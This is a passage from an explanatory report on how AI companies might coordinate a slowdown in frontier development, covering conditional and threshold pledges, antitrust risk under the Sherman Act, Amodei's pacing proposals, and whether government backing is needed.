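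If each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of signing, a pledge that requires all five takes effect 33% of the time, and one that requires any four takes effect 74% of the time. The temptation to wait for others would have to lower each company's chance of signing below 60% to make the four-company pledge less likely to take effect than the five-company one. A threshold is therefore better when the main worry is that one skeptical company will refuse to sign, and unanimity is better when every company is willing but would like the others to go first.

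The drafters would also have to decide what the share measures. If they counted companies, four small ones could trigger the pledge while the largest carried on. If they required 80% of the compute, any company with more than 20% would have a veto. The Kyoto Protocol had a rule of this kind. It required ratification by industrial countries that produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which produced 36%, refused to ratify, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which produced 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

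OpenAI's 2025 provision has a condition too, but one that loosens a promise already in force. If each of five companies had such a clause, and each had a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The other four could then lower their safeguards toward the worst company's level, though they would have to stay above it under OpenAI's requirement to be more protective than the rival.

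### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or jointly limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. A joint pause could count as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

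Felstead shows how the legal risk depends on the design, using a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract among the companies carries the most risk. If each company instead signs a separate contract with one auditor who orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products.

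Verification, notification and penalties would help a pause last, but a plaintiff could use them as proof that an agreement exists. Conditional pledges are particularly vulnerable to this argument. If one company publicly offers to slow down when its rivals do, and they accept, a plaintiff could argue that the statements together form a contract.

Safety may not be a defense to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead accepts that a court might view an argument based on catastrophic risks from AI more favorably, but a company would have to spend years in litigation to find out, and would face triple damages if it lost. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

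Amodei acknowledged the problem in September and, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), asked for an antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss joint limits. Holland & Knight finds that existing exemptions, such as the one for cooperative research, offer only partial protection. The companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable, but they would then have no agreement on pace. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on when a safety pause deserves a full hearing. Congress could go further and require the pause by law, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. An American waiver would not protect the companies from competition authorities elsewhere.

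### Whether companies need a government behind them

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to pace AI because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Regulation would also cover new entrants, and companies that broke the rules would face a legal penalty rather than embarrassment. His November essay proposes a law that requires risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve AI, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next.

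The magazine argues that a cartel is forming, because established companies can afford such rules and start-ups can't. It also questions the evaluators' independence, noting that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years. The contract is large, but it provides only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue. The objection about start-ups is stronger. A pacing law that exempted new companies would let them overtake those that obeyed it, so the law has to burden entrants at some point. A high compute threshold would at least delay that burden until they approached the frontier.

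The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that satellites could count the missiles capped by Cold War treaties, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. A government would need evaluators inside the companies before it could enforce a limit on self-improvement. Even then, Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that companies couldn't easily game.

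Voluntary action is faster than legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that companies should set standards while legislators work, because "passing laws can take time". Companies have also shown some restraint. A 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause and no laboratory complied, but OpenAI suspended part of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei says Anthropic held back one model from February to June 2026. Each company chose its own delay and could end it at will, and neither delay required a rival to do anything.

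The case for government backing is therefore much stronger for joint limits than for evaluators or delays that a company can adopt alone. Trump, whose administration would have to grant a waiver or sign a law, called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's first essay. If the US government changed its position, domestic rules could also prepare for a treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with such rules may be good, although the group's Plan A puts international coordination first. A country that already had inspectors inside its AI companies would have less to build when it joined an agreement. But it could repeal its domestic rules without any other country's consent, so those rules alone would give a rival state little reason to slow its own companies.
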